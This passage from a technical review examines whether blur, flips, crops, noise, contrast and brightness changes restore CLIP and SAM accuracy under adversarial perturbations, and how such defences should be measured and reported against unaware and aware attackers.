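Some simple image changes restore part of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on attacked images, at least when the attacker doesn't know about them. At the very small perturbation budget of 1/255, blurring raised accuracy from almost nothing to between 25% and 48%, depending on the version of CLIP. Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies also helped, but weak random noise had almost no effect. These studies did not test contrast or brightness changes on attacked images, although another study measured how much both reduce accuracy on clean ones.

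### What corruption alone costs CLIP

*BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on clean images after applying each of the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows results at severity level 5 for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP whose Vision Transformer splits each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

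| Corruption at level 5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Brightness | 84.45% | 57.02% | 54.18% |
| Defocus blur | 71.75% | 42.54% | 23.36% |
| Contrast | 62.36% | 34.58% | 17.20% |
| JPEG | 59.43% | 32.43% | 33.26% |
| Gaussian noise | 37.92% | 19.64% | 11.18% |
| Average of all 15 | 61.16% | 35.79% | 24.51% |

Brightness was the least harmful of the 15 corruptions on all three datasets, and Gaussian noise was the most harmful. Lowering contrast reduced accuracy by about 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from the corruption settings, since severity level 5 leaves 15% of the contrast in CIFAR images but only 5% in ImageNet photos.

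Low contrast seems to impair CLIP much more than SAM, whose object score fell by only 17 points at the same ImageNet setting. Even if contrast level 5 removed a perturbation completely, CLIP would probably classify only about 17% of attacked ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 54% for brightness level 5. Milder levels reduce accuracy less, but Maharana and colleagues found a noticeable drop even at level 1 for most corruptions.

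A defender could recover some of this lost accuracy by adapting CLIP to the corruption. The BATCLIP method updates about 0.044% of CLIP's parameters as batches of unlabelled corrupted images arrive. It raised accuracy at contrast level 5 from 62.36% to 82.15% on CIFAR-10, and from 17.20% to 26.14% on ImageNet. None of these images had adversarial perturbations. A model adapted to low-contrast images might also respond more strongly to a perturbation whose contrast has been reduced.

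### Weak noise leaves the attack in place

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested several defences on attacked images from Tiny ImageNet and 16 other datasets. The attacker had full access to CLIP but did not know about the defences, and computed a new perturbation for each image.

On Tiny ImageNet, a Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 1/255 cut accuracy from 57.64% to 0.36%. Adding random noise up to four times as large as the perturbation (4/255) to every pixel value raised accuracy on the attacked images only to 0.57%, and lowered accuracy on clean images to 51.85%.

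To find out why noise failed, Xing and colleagues measured how far it moved CLIP's embedding of an image. If *f*(*x*) is the embedding of image *x*, and *n* is the noise, their measure is

*τ* = ‖*f*(*x* + *n*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖,

the distance moved as a share of the embedding's length. Under weak noise, *τ* was unusually small for attacked images. CLIP's embedding of an attacked dog photo stayed close to the wrong place, while its embedding of a clean dog photo moved more. They call this "false stability". Stronger noise had a disproportionately large effect on the attacked images.

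They argue that an attack moves the image in the few directions that matter most to CLIP, whereas noise is spread over all directions and hardly moves the image back along those few. This explains why noise doesn't undo the attack. It explains less convincingly why attacked embeddings move less than clean ones, because the noise is spread just as thinly in both cases.

The noise was also very weak, with a standard deviation of about 2.3/255, compared with about 20/255 for level 1 Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Stronger noise might displace more of the attacked embeddings, but it would also reduce accuracy on clean images more.

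Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested graded Gaussian noise in *AdvCLIP*, but on a different task and against a different kind of attack. Their attack replaces the pixels in the bottom right corner of every image with one universal patch. They tested it mainly on image-text retrieval, in which a system built on CLIP finds the text that best matches a picture, or the reverse. As the noise grew stronger, retrieval accuracy fell considerably, while the attack lost only a little of its effect.

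Even that small loss may not mean that the noise disrupted the patch. Zhou and colleagues measured the attack's effect as the difference between retrieval scores on clean and attacked images. As in the SAM3 tests, this difference can shrink just because the clean score falls. They also tested retrieval rather than zero-shot classification, and their systems included a layer trained for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how noise affects a small perturbation spread over a whole image.

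### Averaging over flipped and cropped copies

Xing and colleagues also tested a defence that makes nine altered copies of each image and combines CLIP's predictions for them. The copies are a mirror image, four crops, and the mirror images of those crops. On Tiny ImageNet, the defence raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0.36% to 19.40%, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than a percentage point.

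The next table gives averages over the other 16 datasets, this time under ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Nine flipped and cropped copies | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |

Averaging predictions over the altered copies recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the attack at 1/255, and about an eighth at 4/255. The result at 4/255 is close to the 8.63% that Su and Balogh measured for a similar defence on 13 datasets. At 1/255 the standard deviation over three runs averaged about 4 points, and was 7.3 points on a dataset of pet photos. Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, also makes altered copies, but uses them to correct the image's embedding instead of averaging the predictions.

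The noise in the table looks harmless on clean images only because of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which it happened to raise accuracy from 42.59% to 53.24%. Without EuroSAT, the noise would have lowered average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Xing and colleagues don't explain why the copies work so much better than noise, but the linear classifier described earlier suggests one reason. A flip or crop moves most of the attacker's changes to positions with different weights, so many of them cancel out, whereas noise leaves them all where they were. CLIP can still recognise what the picture shows, such as a dog facing the other way.

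Averaging can then deal with what remains of the attack. Suppose CLIP gives these probabilities for three copies of an attacked dog photo:

| Copy | Dog | Strongest wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 40% | Fox, 45% |
| Upper left crop | 40% | Wolf, 50% |
| Lower right crop | 45% | Sofa, 40% |

CLIP gets two of the three copies wrong. But the average probability for "dog" is about 42%, while fox, wolf and sofa average no more than about 17% each if the other copies give them almost no probability. Averaging favours the correct class because it stays the same across copies while the errors vary.

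Averaging over noisy copies would help much less if the perturbation pushed every copy towards the same wrong class. The same probably applies to averaging over several contrast or brightness levels, because these changes don't move the perturbation either. Xing and colleagues did not report accuracy for a single flip or crop, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from moving the perturbation and how much from averaging.

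### Blur works better on larger versions of CLIP

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results for a single simple change, a low-pass filter, which blurs the image by weakening fine detail. Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter, among other defences, on the same 16 datasets against ten steps of projected gradient descent at 1/255.

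The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for individual datasets or groups of datasets. For ViT-B/16 on filtered clean images, the paper reports an average of 56.7%, but its scores for the 16 datasets average 60.4%. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than ViT-B/16, so it represents the image more coarsely. ViT-L/14 is a much larger network with smaller patches.

| Version of CLIP | Clean | Clean, filtered | Attacked | Attacked, filtered |
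|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5% | 56.5% | 3.3% | 24.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6% | 60.4% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 1.7% | 48.4% |

With ViT-L/14, the filter recovered more than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about 2 points. With ViT-B/32, it recovered a little over a third and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. A defender who tested only the smallest version would underestimate how well blur can work.

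Blur helps because these attacks depend heavily on fine detail. Nie and colleagues found that attackers who could change only the coarse structure of an image needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as an ordinary attack did with 2/255.

The filter was less effective against a stronger attack, which used 50 steps of APGD (a self-tuning version of projected gradient descent) with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy on filtered images was 30.8% on six datasets of general objects and 8.2% on four datasets with finer distinctions, such as pet breeds or car models. Without an attack, CLIP's accuracy was 79.4% and 76.2%, respectively.

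Smoothing did far worse in a test of a universal perturbation on CLIP. In *One Perturbation is Enough*, Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce the perturbation, with a budget of 12/255. The attack, C-PGC, also replaces one word in each text. They made the perturbation using ALBEF, another model that matches images with text, and tested it on ALBEF and two versions of CLIP.

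The table shows how often the attack turned a correct retrieval into an incorrect one when the model had to find the right text for a picture. Lower figures are better for the defender.

| Defence | ALBEF | CLIP, Vision Transformer | CLIP, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 43.10% | 54.40% |
| Average smoothing | 29.09% | 42.98% | 49.74% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 37.92% | 42.49% | 50.00% |
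| JPEG | 59.30% | 41.26% | 53.50% |
| NRP | 32.33% | 48.40% | 59.72% |
| DiffPure | 64.34% | 78.08% | 82.25% |

Simple smoothing prevented more than half of the successful attacks on ALBEF but made almost no difference on CLIP. One possible reason is the replaced word, which no image change can restore. If that word alone spoiled most of the 43% of retrievals, smoothing could not have helped much. Another is that a perturbation made for ALBEF fools CLIP mainly through coarse patterns, which smoothing preserves. Fang and colleagues also resized their training images and added noise to them, so the perturbation had to work under both changes.

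The last two rows are learned purification methods. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attack appeared almost twice as successful with DiffPure on the Vision Transformer version of CLIP. The most likely explanation is that DiffPure changed the images enough to spoil retrieval by itself, since the success rate counts every failed retrieval, whatever the cause. A score for clean images passed through DiffPure would settle this, but the table of defences doesn't include one.

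### Computing a correction for each image

More elaborate defences use noise or blur to recognise an attacked image, then compute a correction for it. They need more computation than a contrast change because they run an optimisation like the attacker's on each suspicious image.

Xing and colleagues based their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), on false stability. It has three steps:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and calculate *τ*.
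2. If *τ* is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. If *τ* is lower, look for a perturbation of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is, and classify the image with that perturbation added.

The last step doesn't use the correct label or any text. It relies on the attacked embedding being badly placed, so that moving away from it is likely to help. At 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.70% to 39.17%, about 6 points more than the flipped and cropped copies did. On Tiny ImageNet under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two defences were almost equal, at 19.75% and 19.40%.

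Moving the embedding away can also make CLIP misclassify a clean image. TTC lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photos from 59.69% to 49.39%. For attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five optimisation steps instead of two. Accuracy then fell to 34.00% on clean ImageNet photos and reached only 12.68% on attacked ones.

Some of TTC's average gain also comes from a dataset on which CLIP did little better than guessing even before the attack. The task in PCAM, one of the 16 datasets, is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour. CLIP classifies 52.02% of the clean images correctly, and guessing between the two answers would get about half right. The attack lowered CLIP's accuracy to 0.08%, and TTC raised it to 52.85%. This gain of about 53 points contributes about 3.3 points to TTC's average gain of 36.5.

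Nie and colleagues use blur instead of noise to recognise attacks. Their method, called CSR after the paper's title, compares the embedding of an image with the embedding of its blurred copy. Clean images have similar embeddings before and after blurring, while those of attacked images change sharply. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it looks for a small change to the image, again of up to 4/255, that maximises

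similarity to the blurred copy − similarity to the image as received.

The image starts unchanged, so the second similarity is 1. If the first is 0.6, the total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A change that raised the first similarity to 0.8 and lowered the second to 0.5 would give a total of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. CSR takes three optimisation steps and keeps the best result. The blurred copy roughly indicates where the correct embedding lies, and TTC has no such guide.

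Attacked images are unusually stable under weak noise and unusually unstable under blur. These results are consistent because noise adds to the perturbation without removing it, whereas blur removes much of it. Blur also separated attacked images from clean ones well. In tests at 1/255, a randomly chosen attacked image had a lower similarity than a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time on every dataset tested.

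Nie and colleagues compared the defences on ViT-B/16. The last column covers only the six datasets of general objects and uses the 50-step APGD attack.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255, general objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Flipped and cropped copies | 63.2% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 60.4% | 34.5% | 30.8% |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% |
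| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 66.4% |

The plain filter beat TTC in all three columns, and TTC barely helped against the stronger attack. TTC also did much worse here than in its original tests, even at 1/255. The two teams probably used different versions of CLIP, since their accuracy on clean ImageNet photos differs by about 4 points. If so, results from one version are a poor guide to results from another.

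CSR is also faster than TTC. On one graphics processor, CSR took 4.2 milliseconds for a clean image and 26 for an attacked one, while TTC took 33 to 35 for either. Ordinary CLIP took 3.4 milliseconds per image.

### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

With CSR, CLIP classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones on some datasets, which a simple recovery of lost accuracy would not explain. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it classified 66.3% of attacked images correctly and 63.0% of clean ones. On a dataset of aircraft, the scores were 31.2% and 22.7%.

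Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images contain information about the boundaries between classes. The attacker usually knows the correct label and pushes the image directly away from it, so a defence that pushes the image back tends to move it towards the correct class, even when CLIP would have misclassified the clean image.

Tests with other kinds of attack support this explanation. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR's accuracy was 60.3% when the attacker pushed the image away from the text for its correct class. It fell to 49.7% when the attacker ignored the label and pushed the embedding away from its original position, and to 46.9% when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images scored between 46.2% and 46.7% under all three attacks, so CSR's lower scores were not simply due to stronger attacks. CSR still recovers a great deal of accuracy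 under the last two attacks, but its highest scores overstate how well it restores the original prediction.

### What an aware attacker could do

The attackers in these tests were all unaware of the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an aware attacker could target TTC. At each step of the attack, the attacker would simulate a one-step version of the counterattack and choose a perturbation that still caused an error afterwards. They accept that this may break the defence but give no results.

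An attacker who knows about the blur could target it in the same way, by applying the filter during the optimisation so that only changes that survive it count. The 16/255 figure for coarse perturbations suggests that this would require a large perturbation, and Nie and colleagues report that coarse perturbations leave visible wavy patterns. But the filter weakens fine detail without removing all of it, so the attacker could still use some fine detail and might need a perturbation well below 16/255.

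An attacker can also avoid the problem by changing only the colours. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that gives each colour channel its own curve, a rule that replaces each old value with a new one. For example, a curve might turn every red value of 100 into 130. The attack doesn't use the usual limit on perturbation size, so the change can be visible. It lowered CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%. CSR raised this only to 3.7%, and TTC to 6.4%, because blurring doesn't remove the misleading colours.

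### What to expect from contrast and brightness

Contrast and brightness changes are more like the noise that failed than the flips, crops and blur that worked. They could still restore some predictions, but only a direct test could show how many. That would take little new work, since code for both corruptions and several of these attacks is public.

The contrast corruption is itself a colour curve, a straight line for each channel, so it could undo the colour attack if it roughly reversed the attacker's curves. Such a match would happen only by chance, because the attacker's curves can bend in many places and differ between images, while each severity level applies the same fixed reduction to every image.

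## How should results across severity levels be measured and reported?

Testing a corruption at each severity level *s* gives a score *B*(*s*) on clean images and a score *A*(*s*) on attacked ones. Authors often report only the difference between them, which can make a nearly useless corruption look effective.

### The fault in the score difference

The DarkSAM paper defines "attack success rate" as the clean mIoU minus the attacked mIoU. The term more often means the share of correct predictions that an attack turns into errors, so the figures are easy to misread. With point prompts on ADE20K, the attack cut mIoU from 65.39% to 0.43%. Almost none of the segmentation survived, but the reported rate of 64.96% could be taken to mean that a third did. On Cityscapes the attack left an even lower mIoU, 0.07%, but the rate was only 50.63% because the clean score was lower.

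Readers can allow for this if they know the clean score and it stays fixed. Under a corruption, the clean score changes from level to level. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers:

| | No corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, *B* | 70% | 40% |
| Attacked images, *A* | 10% | 15% |
| Gap, *B* − *A* | 60 points | 25 points |

The gap shrinks by more than half, so the attack looks much less successful. But 30 of the 35 points come from damage to clean images. In general,

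[*B*(0) − *A*(0)] − [*B*(*s*) − *A*(*s*)] = [*B*(0) − *B*(*s*)] + [*A*(*s*) − *A*(0)].

The reduction in the gap is the loss on clean images plus the gain on attacked ones, so doing worse on clean images makes the reduction larger. A corruption that turned every image the same plain grey would close the gap completely, because the clean and attacked images would be identical.

The gap at level *s* still measures how much further a perturbation harms images that already have low contrast, such as those from a camera in fog. It doesn't show whether to lower the contrast of good images.

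Other measures partly fix the problem. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), a paper on attacks that alter a model's weights, counts successful attacks only among inputs that the defended model classifies correctly without an attack, to make defences with different clean accuracy comparable. In the example, this success rate would fall from about 86% (60/70) to 63% (25/40), assuming that the model classifies every image correctly when clean if it does so under attack. That is still a large drop for a gain of 5 points in accuracy under attack, because the corruption has removed many images from the count.

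*BUZz* (2019) instead measures the drop from the clean score without the defence to the attacked score with it, *B*(0) − *A*(*s*). In the example, this drop shrinks only from 60 points to 55. A defence can't improve this figure by lowering the score on clean images, but the figure also doesn't show how much the defence lowers that score.

### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction divides the gain on attacked images by the score that the attack took away:

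(*A*(*s*) − *A*(0)) / (*B*(0) − *A*(0)).

In the example it is 5/60, or about 8%. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same formula, under the name "defense recovery", to test JPEG compression, median filtering and noise on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. A value of 0 means the defence had no effect on the attacked score, and 1 means it restored the clean score. A negative value means it made the attacked score worse, which sometimes happened with noise.

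*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) uses only the numerator, the number of points gained. In its examples, a gain of 10 points is good if a model without a defence still classifies 85% of attacked images correctly, but the gain should be at least 25 points if the model classifies only 40% correctly. Dividing by the loss makes this kind of adjustment automatically.

The clean score at the same level limits the fraction. In the example, even complete removal of the perturbation would normally recover only (40 − 10)/60, or 50%. The attacked images gained 5 of the 30 points available, so most of the perturbation's effect remained.

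The fraction is unreliable when the attack is weak. One version of UAP-SAM2 lowered SAM3's average precision by only 2.6 points, so a chance improvement of one point would look like a 38% recovery.

The recovery fraction measures the overall benefit better than the destruction rate does, because it also accounts for correct predictions that an image change makes wrong. In the photograph experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the recovery fraction for the fast attack was only 0.2%, while the destruction rate was 12.5%.

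### When does corrupting every image pay?

A defender who can't tell which images are attacked has to corrupt all of them. Suppose attacked images make up a share *q* of the inputs. The average score is

(1 − *q*) × *B*(0) + *q* × *A*(0) without the corruption, and

(1 − *q*) × *B*(*s*) + *q* × *A*(*s*) with it.

The second is higher when the gain on attacked images, multiplied by their share, exceeds the loss on clean images, multiplied by theirs:

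*q* × [*A*(*s*) − *A*(0)] > (1 − *q*) × [*B*(0) − *B*(*s*)].

Solving for *q* gives the break-even share, above which the corruption pays:

(*B*(0) − *B*(*s*)) / [(*B*(0) − *B*(*s*)) + (*A*(*s*) − *A*(0))].

This is valid only if *A*(*s*) is greater than *A*(0). If the corruption harms clean images and doesn't help attacked ones, it is never worth using. If it helps attacked images without harming clean ones, as flipping and cropping did for CLIP in Su and Balogh's tests, it is worth using however rare attacks are.

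In the example, 30 of the 35 points by which the gap shrank came from harm to clean images. The break-even share is the same fraction, 30/35, so the defence improves overall accuracy only if more than 86% of inputs are attacked.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, made the same comparison for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on attacked images. The training lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and was worthwhile only if at least about 17% of inputs were attacked. They pointed out that researchers usually test defences with either every input attacked or none, while a real system is likely to face a mix of attacked and clean inputs.

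For the low-pass filter on CLIP at a budget of 1/255, the formula gives about 4% for ViT-L/14 and 16% for ViT-B/32. Even 4% would be a high attack rate for most systems. If one input in 100 is an attack, a defence that gains 40 points on attacked images can lose only 0.4 points on clean ones before it lowers overall accuracy.

The formula assumes that all errors do equal harm, which is often false. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a loan-approval model. After an ordinary mistake, the borrower may repay the money or a court may order repayment, but an attacker may have moved it beyond reach. If an error on an attacked input does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain on attacked images should be multiplied by *k*. With *k* = 10, the break-even share in the earlier example falls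 from 86% to 30/(30 + 50), or about 38%.

Segmentation results need extra caution because a point of mIoU isn't always worth the same. A rise from 10% to 15% probably helps nobody, since both masks are unusable, while a drop from 70% to 40% could make a usable mask useless. A break-even share calculated from mIoU would then be too low.

### Averaging over levels and picking the best one

Averaging over severity levels makes sense for a benchmark such as ImageNet-C, because a model in ordinary use can't choose how bad its images will be. A defender does choose the level. Here is another invented example, in which a mild corruption works well and a strong one doesn't:

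| Level | Clean | Attacked | Recovery fraction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 69% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 30% | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | 3% | 94% |

Averaged over levels 1 to 5, the clean score is 57.2% and the attacked score is 23.4%. These averages give a recovery fraction of 22% and a break-even share of 49%, which make the corruption look like a poor defence even though it is a fairly good one at level 1. The average also depends on how the scale's designers spaced the levels.

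Averaging recovery fractions over different attacks or datasets also gives small losses as much weight as large ones. Suppose a weak attack lowers the score by 2 points and a defence recovers both, while a strong attack lowers it by 60 points and the defence recovers none. The average recovery fraction is 50%, but the defence has recovered only 2 of the 62 points lost. It is safer to average the scores before computing the fraction, or to report each result separately.

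Zhang and colleagues averaged the fractions but also reported tasks separately and warned against relying on the average. Among the eight tasks, recovery was highest for sliding a plate and lowest for balancing a pole on a cart. They suggest that the plate remains easy to recognise after filtering, while the filter can blur the thin pole the agent needs to see.

Picking the best level after the test does the opposite and makes a defence look better than it is. Suppose corruption has no effect at any level, and chance varies each measured score with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of five levels will show a gain of about 2.3 points on average, and the best of 95 settings (19 corruptions at five levels each) will show about 5 points, as large as the gain in the first example. Tests that reuse the same images have correlated errors, so the effect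 would usually be smaller, but it wouldn't disappear.

Researchers should choose the severity level on one set of images and test it on another. They should also consider clean images when choosing, since the level with the highest score on attacked images may lower the score on clean images too much. Both scores should come from the same level, because a defender who doesn't know which images are attacked can't apply level 5 to those and level 1 to the rest.

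### What authors should report

Papers should report the clean and attacked scores at every level, including 0. Both formulas need the level 0 scores, and the other levels show whether a mild corruption would have worked better. Charts show the overall pattern, but readers can't measure small gains precisely from them. If a reader misjudges each attacked score by up to 2 points, a true gain of 5 points could look like anything from 1 to 9.

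A paper should report each severity level with the constant it selects and the name and version of the software, since the same level can select different constants for different datasets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends releasing the code with a full list of the other software it needs, because a short paper can rarely describe every detail of a defence. It cites one team that spent five times longer rebuilding published defences than testing them.

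Image size matters for any corruption with a length in pixels. A blur of 4 pixels on a photo 4,096 pixels wide becomes a blur of 1 pixel when the photo is shrunk to 1,024, so authors should say whether they corrupted images before or after resizing. The order can also matter for contrast if images are padded. In the DarkSAM paper, Zhou and colleagues padded photos that weren't square. If the padding is black and fills a quarter of the image, it lowers a channel mean of 120 to 90. A contrast change at level 5 would then change a pixel value of 120 to 91.5, but would leave it at 120 without the padding.

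Authors should also confirm that they applied the corruption after the perturbation, because lowering the contrast before the attack is a harder test for the defence.

The perturbation budget matters because a corruption that fails at 10/255 might still work at 4/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. The plot also helps catch faulty attacks, since a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. Zhou and colleagues tested DarkSAM at budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 without applying any corruption, and at 6/255 the attack still lowered mIoU by more than 45 points on average. Corruption tests at the same budgets would have shown whether weaker versions of the attack were easier to remove.

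Variation between images shows whether a gain could be due to chance. Suppose a corruption raises the number of correct predictions on 100 attacked images from 10 to 15. The standard error of the gain is about 2 points if the corruption fixed five images and spoiled none, but about 5 points, as large as the gain itself, if it fixed 15 and spoiled 10. Authors should record the result for each image as well as the average. For universal perturbations, they should also repeat the test with several perturbations, since one may be unusually easy or hard to remove.

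Finally, authors should say how they chose the severity level and whether they chose it before the test. Carlini and colleagues ask for similar information about attack settings. They also recommend showing that a defence with adjustable strength fails when the strength is set wrongly, which is another reason to publish results for every level.

### How published tests compare

The table shows what the three papers on universal perturbations against the Segment Anything models report about their corruption tests.

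| | Zhou and colleagues, DarkSAM | Zhou and colleagues, UAP-SAM2 | Zhou and colleagues, AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Not given in the text | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Scores | Chart only | Chart, trend in words | Chart, approximate ranges |
| Constants | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Corruption software | imagecorruptions, no version | Not given | Not given |
| Image size | 1024 × 1024 | 1024 × 1024 | 1008 × 1008 |
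| Corruption before or after resizing | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Budget | 10/255 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| Random seeds | Eight, but without corruption | One | Several, but without corruption |

The DarkSAM text doesn't give enough information to calculate the recovery fraction or the break-even share. The UAP-SAM2 description allows a rough estimate of both. The clean score fell while the attacked score hardly changed, so the recovery fraction must be close to 0 and the break-even share close to 100%.

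The ranges for AdvPCS allow a firmer estimate. The strongest corruptions lost about 30 points on clean images and gained at most 15 on attacked ones. The break-even share of attacked images is therefore at least 30/45, so the defence would improve overall results only if more than two thirds of inputs were attacked.

A complete set of scores for one corruption is only 12 numbers, one clean and one attacked score at each of six levels. The researchers must already have had the numbers for the levels in their charts.

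## What does failure against an unaware attacker prove?

If a preprocessing defence fails against an unaware attacker, it will also fail against an aware one who has the same budget and the same access to the model. The aware attacker can simply reuse the unaware attacker's perturbation. For a corruption at severity level *s*, the scores on attacked images therefore satisfy

*A*(*s*) with an aware attacker ≤ *A*(*s*) with an unaware attacker.

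In the AdvPCS tests, for example, SAM3's mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15% under the spatter and saturate corruptions. An attacker who knew about those corruptions could also have kept it below 15%, and perhaps pushed it lower.

The inequality assumes that the aware attacker uses whichever perturbation works best. An attack rebuilt for the defence can be weaker than the original, as happened when Wang and colleagues retrained their perturbation against a fine-tuned SAM3. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest running several attacks and scoring each image by the most damaging one. If the unaware attack is among them, the inequality always holds.

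A defence that stops unaware attackers may still do nothing against aware ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting attacked images. They used the unaware attacker as the first and easiest test, and noted that a method that fails it will fail the harder tests too. On CIFAR-10, two of the detectors did badly even on this first test, because catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images. On MNIST, the same two detectors caught about 98% of unaware attacks. Aware attackers evaded both detectors every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average.

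### How image transformations seemed to work

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that their best defences stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Both kinds of attacker were unaware of the defence. The black-box attacker also had no access to the defender's classifier, which was trained on transformed images, and used an ordinary classifier instead.

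Two of the transformations were fairly elaborate. One ignored a random half of the pixel values and rebuilt the simplest picture that fitted the rest. The other, image quilting, replaced each small patch with a similar patch from a clean photo. Guo and colleagues thought these would be hard to attack because the random choices differed each time and an attacker could not easily calculate a gradient through them, which would show how the model's error changes with each pixel value.

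Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the good results, with accuracy above 60% for the strongest defences. They then attacked with knowledge of the transformations, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, even at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered. The classifier every time gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, including this one. Seven relied on hidden or unreliable gradients, and they broke six completely and one partly.

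Hidden gradients give false security because they make harmful perturbations harder to find without making them rarer. Suppose a defence reduces each colour channel to eight possible values. Most small changes to a pixel then don't change the result, so the calculated gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The model's accuracy stays high, and the defence looks strong. But the defence must keep the image close to the original for the model to recognise it, so an attacker can estimate the useful directions well enough without the exact gradient.

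Randomness has a similar weakness. A perturbation tuned to one random draw may fail on the next, but the attacker can look for one that works on most draws. The defender can't vary the draws too much, because the model must still classify clean images correctly under nearly all of them.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has this problem, including a single-step attack doing more damage than an iterative attack, which should be stronger. In Stalder and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with noise as the only defence, the single-step attack did slightly more damage than the iterative one until the iterative attack averaged over several draws of the noise.

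### Why more randomness does not solve the problem

Many random defences are weak even against attackers who don't average over random draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), repeated published attacks on five random defences. Their attacks still took the defence into account but used only one random draw at each step. Against the defence from Guo and colleagues, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,000 gradient calculations, compared with 100% for the original attack with 30,000. The randomness largely averages out over many small steps, each with a new draw.

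A defender can add more randomness, but this makes the model misclassify more clean images, so the defender usually trains the model to tolerate it. Gao and colleagues proved, in a simple setting, that this tolerance takes the protection away again. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move each input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

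| | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs | Attacked score as a share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence seems to help at first and then stops helping as accuracy on clean inputs recovers. But the middle column shows that, in this example, the defence never raises the classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs. It seems to help only because it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A strong corruption can shrink the gap between clean and attacked accuracy in the same way.

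BaRT, a defence that applies several random image changes in a row, showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning a classifier on the changed images raised its accuracy on clean images above 90%, but attacks succeeded almost every time.

The argument also applies to a fixed contrast change. If a model gives every image the same label before and after the change, the change can't correct any errors.

Gao and colleagues do see a use for random defences against attackers who know little about the transformations and can send the model only a few images. These attackers may not get enough information to average out the randomness.

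### Recent tests with both kinds of attacker

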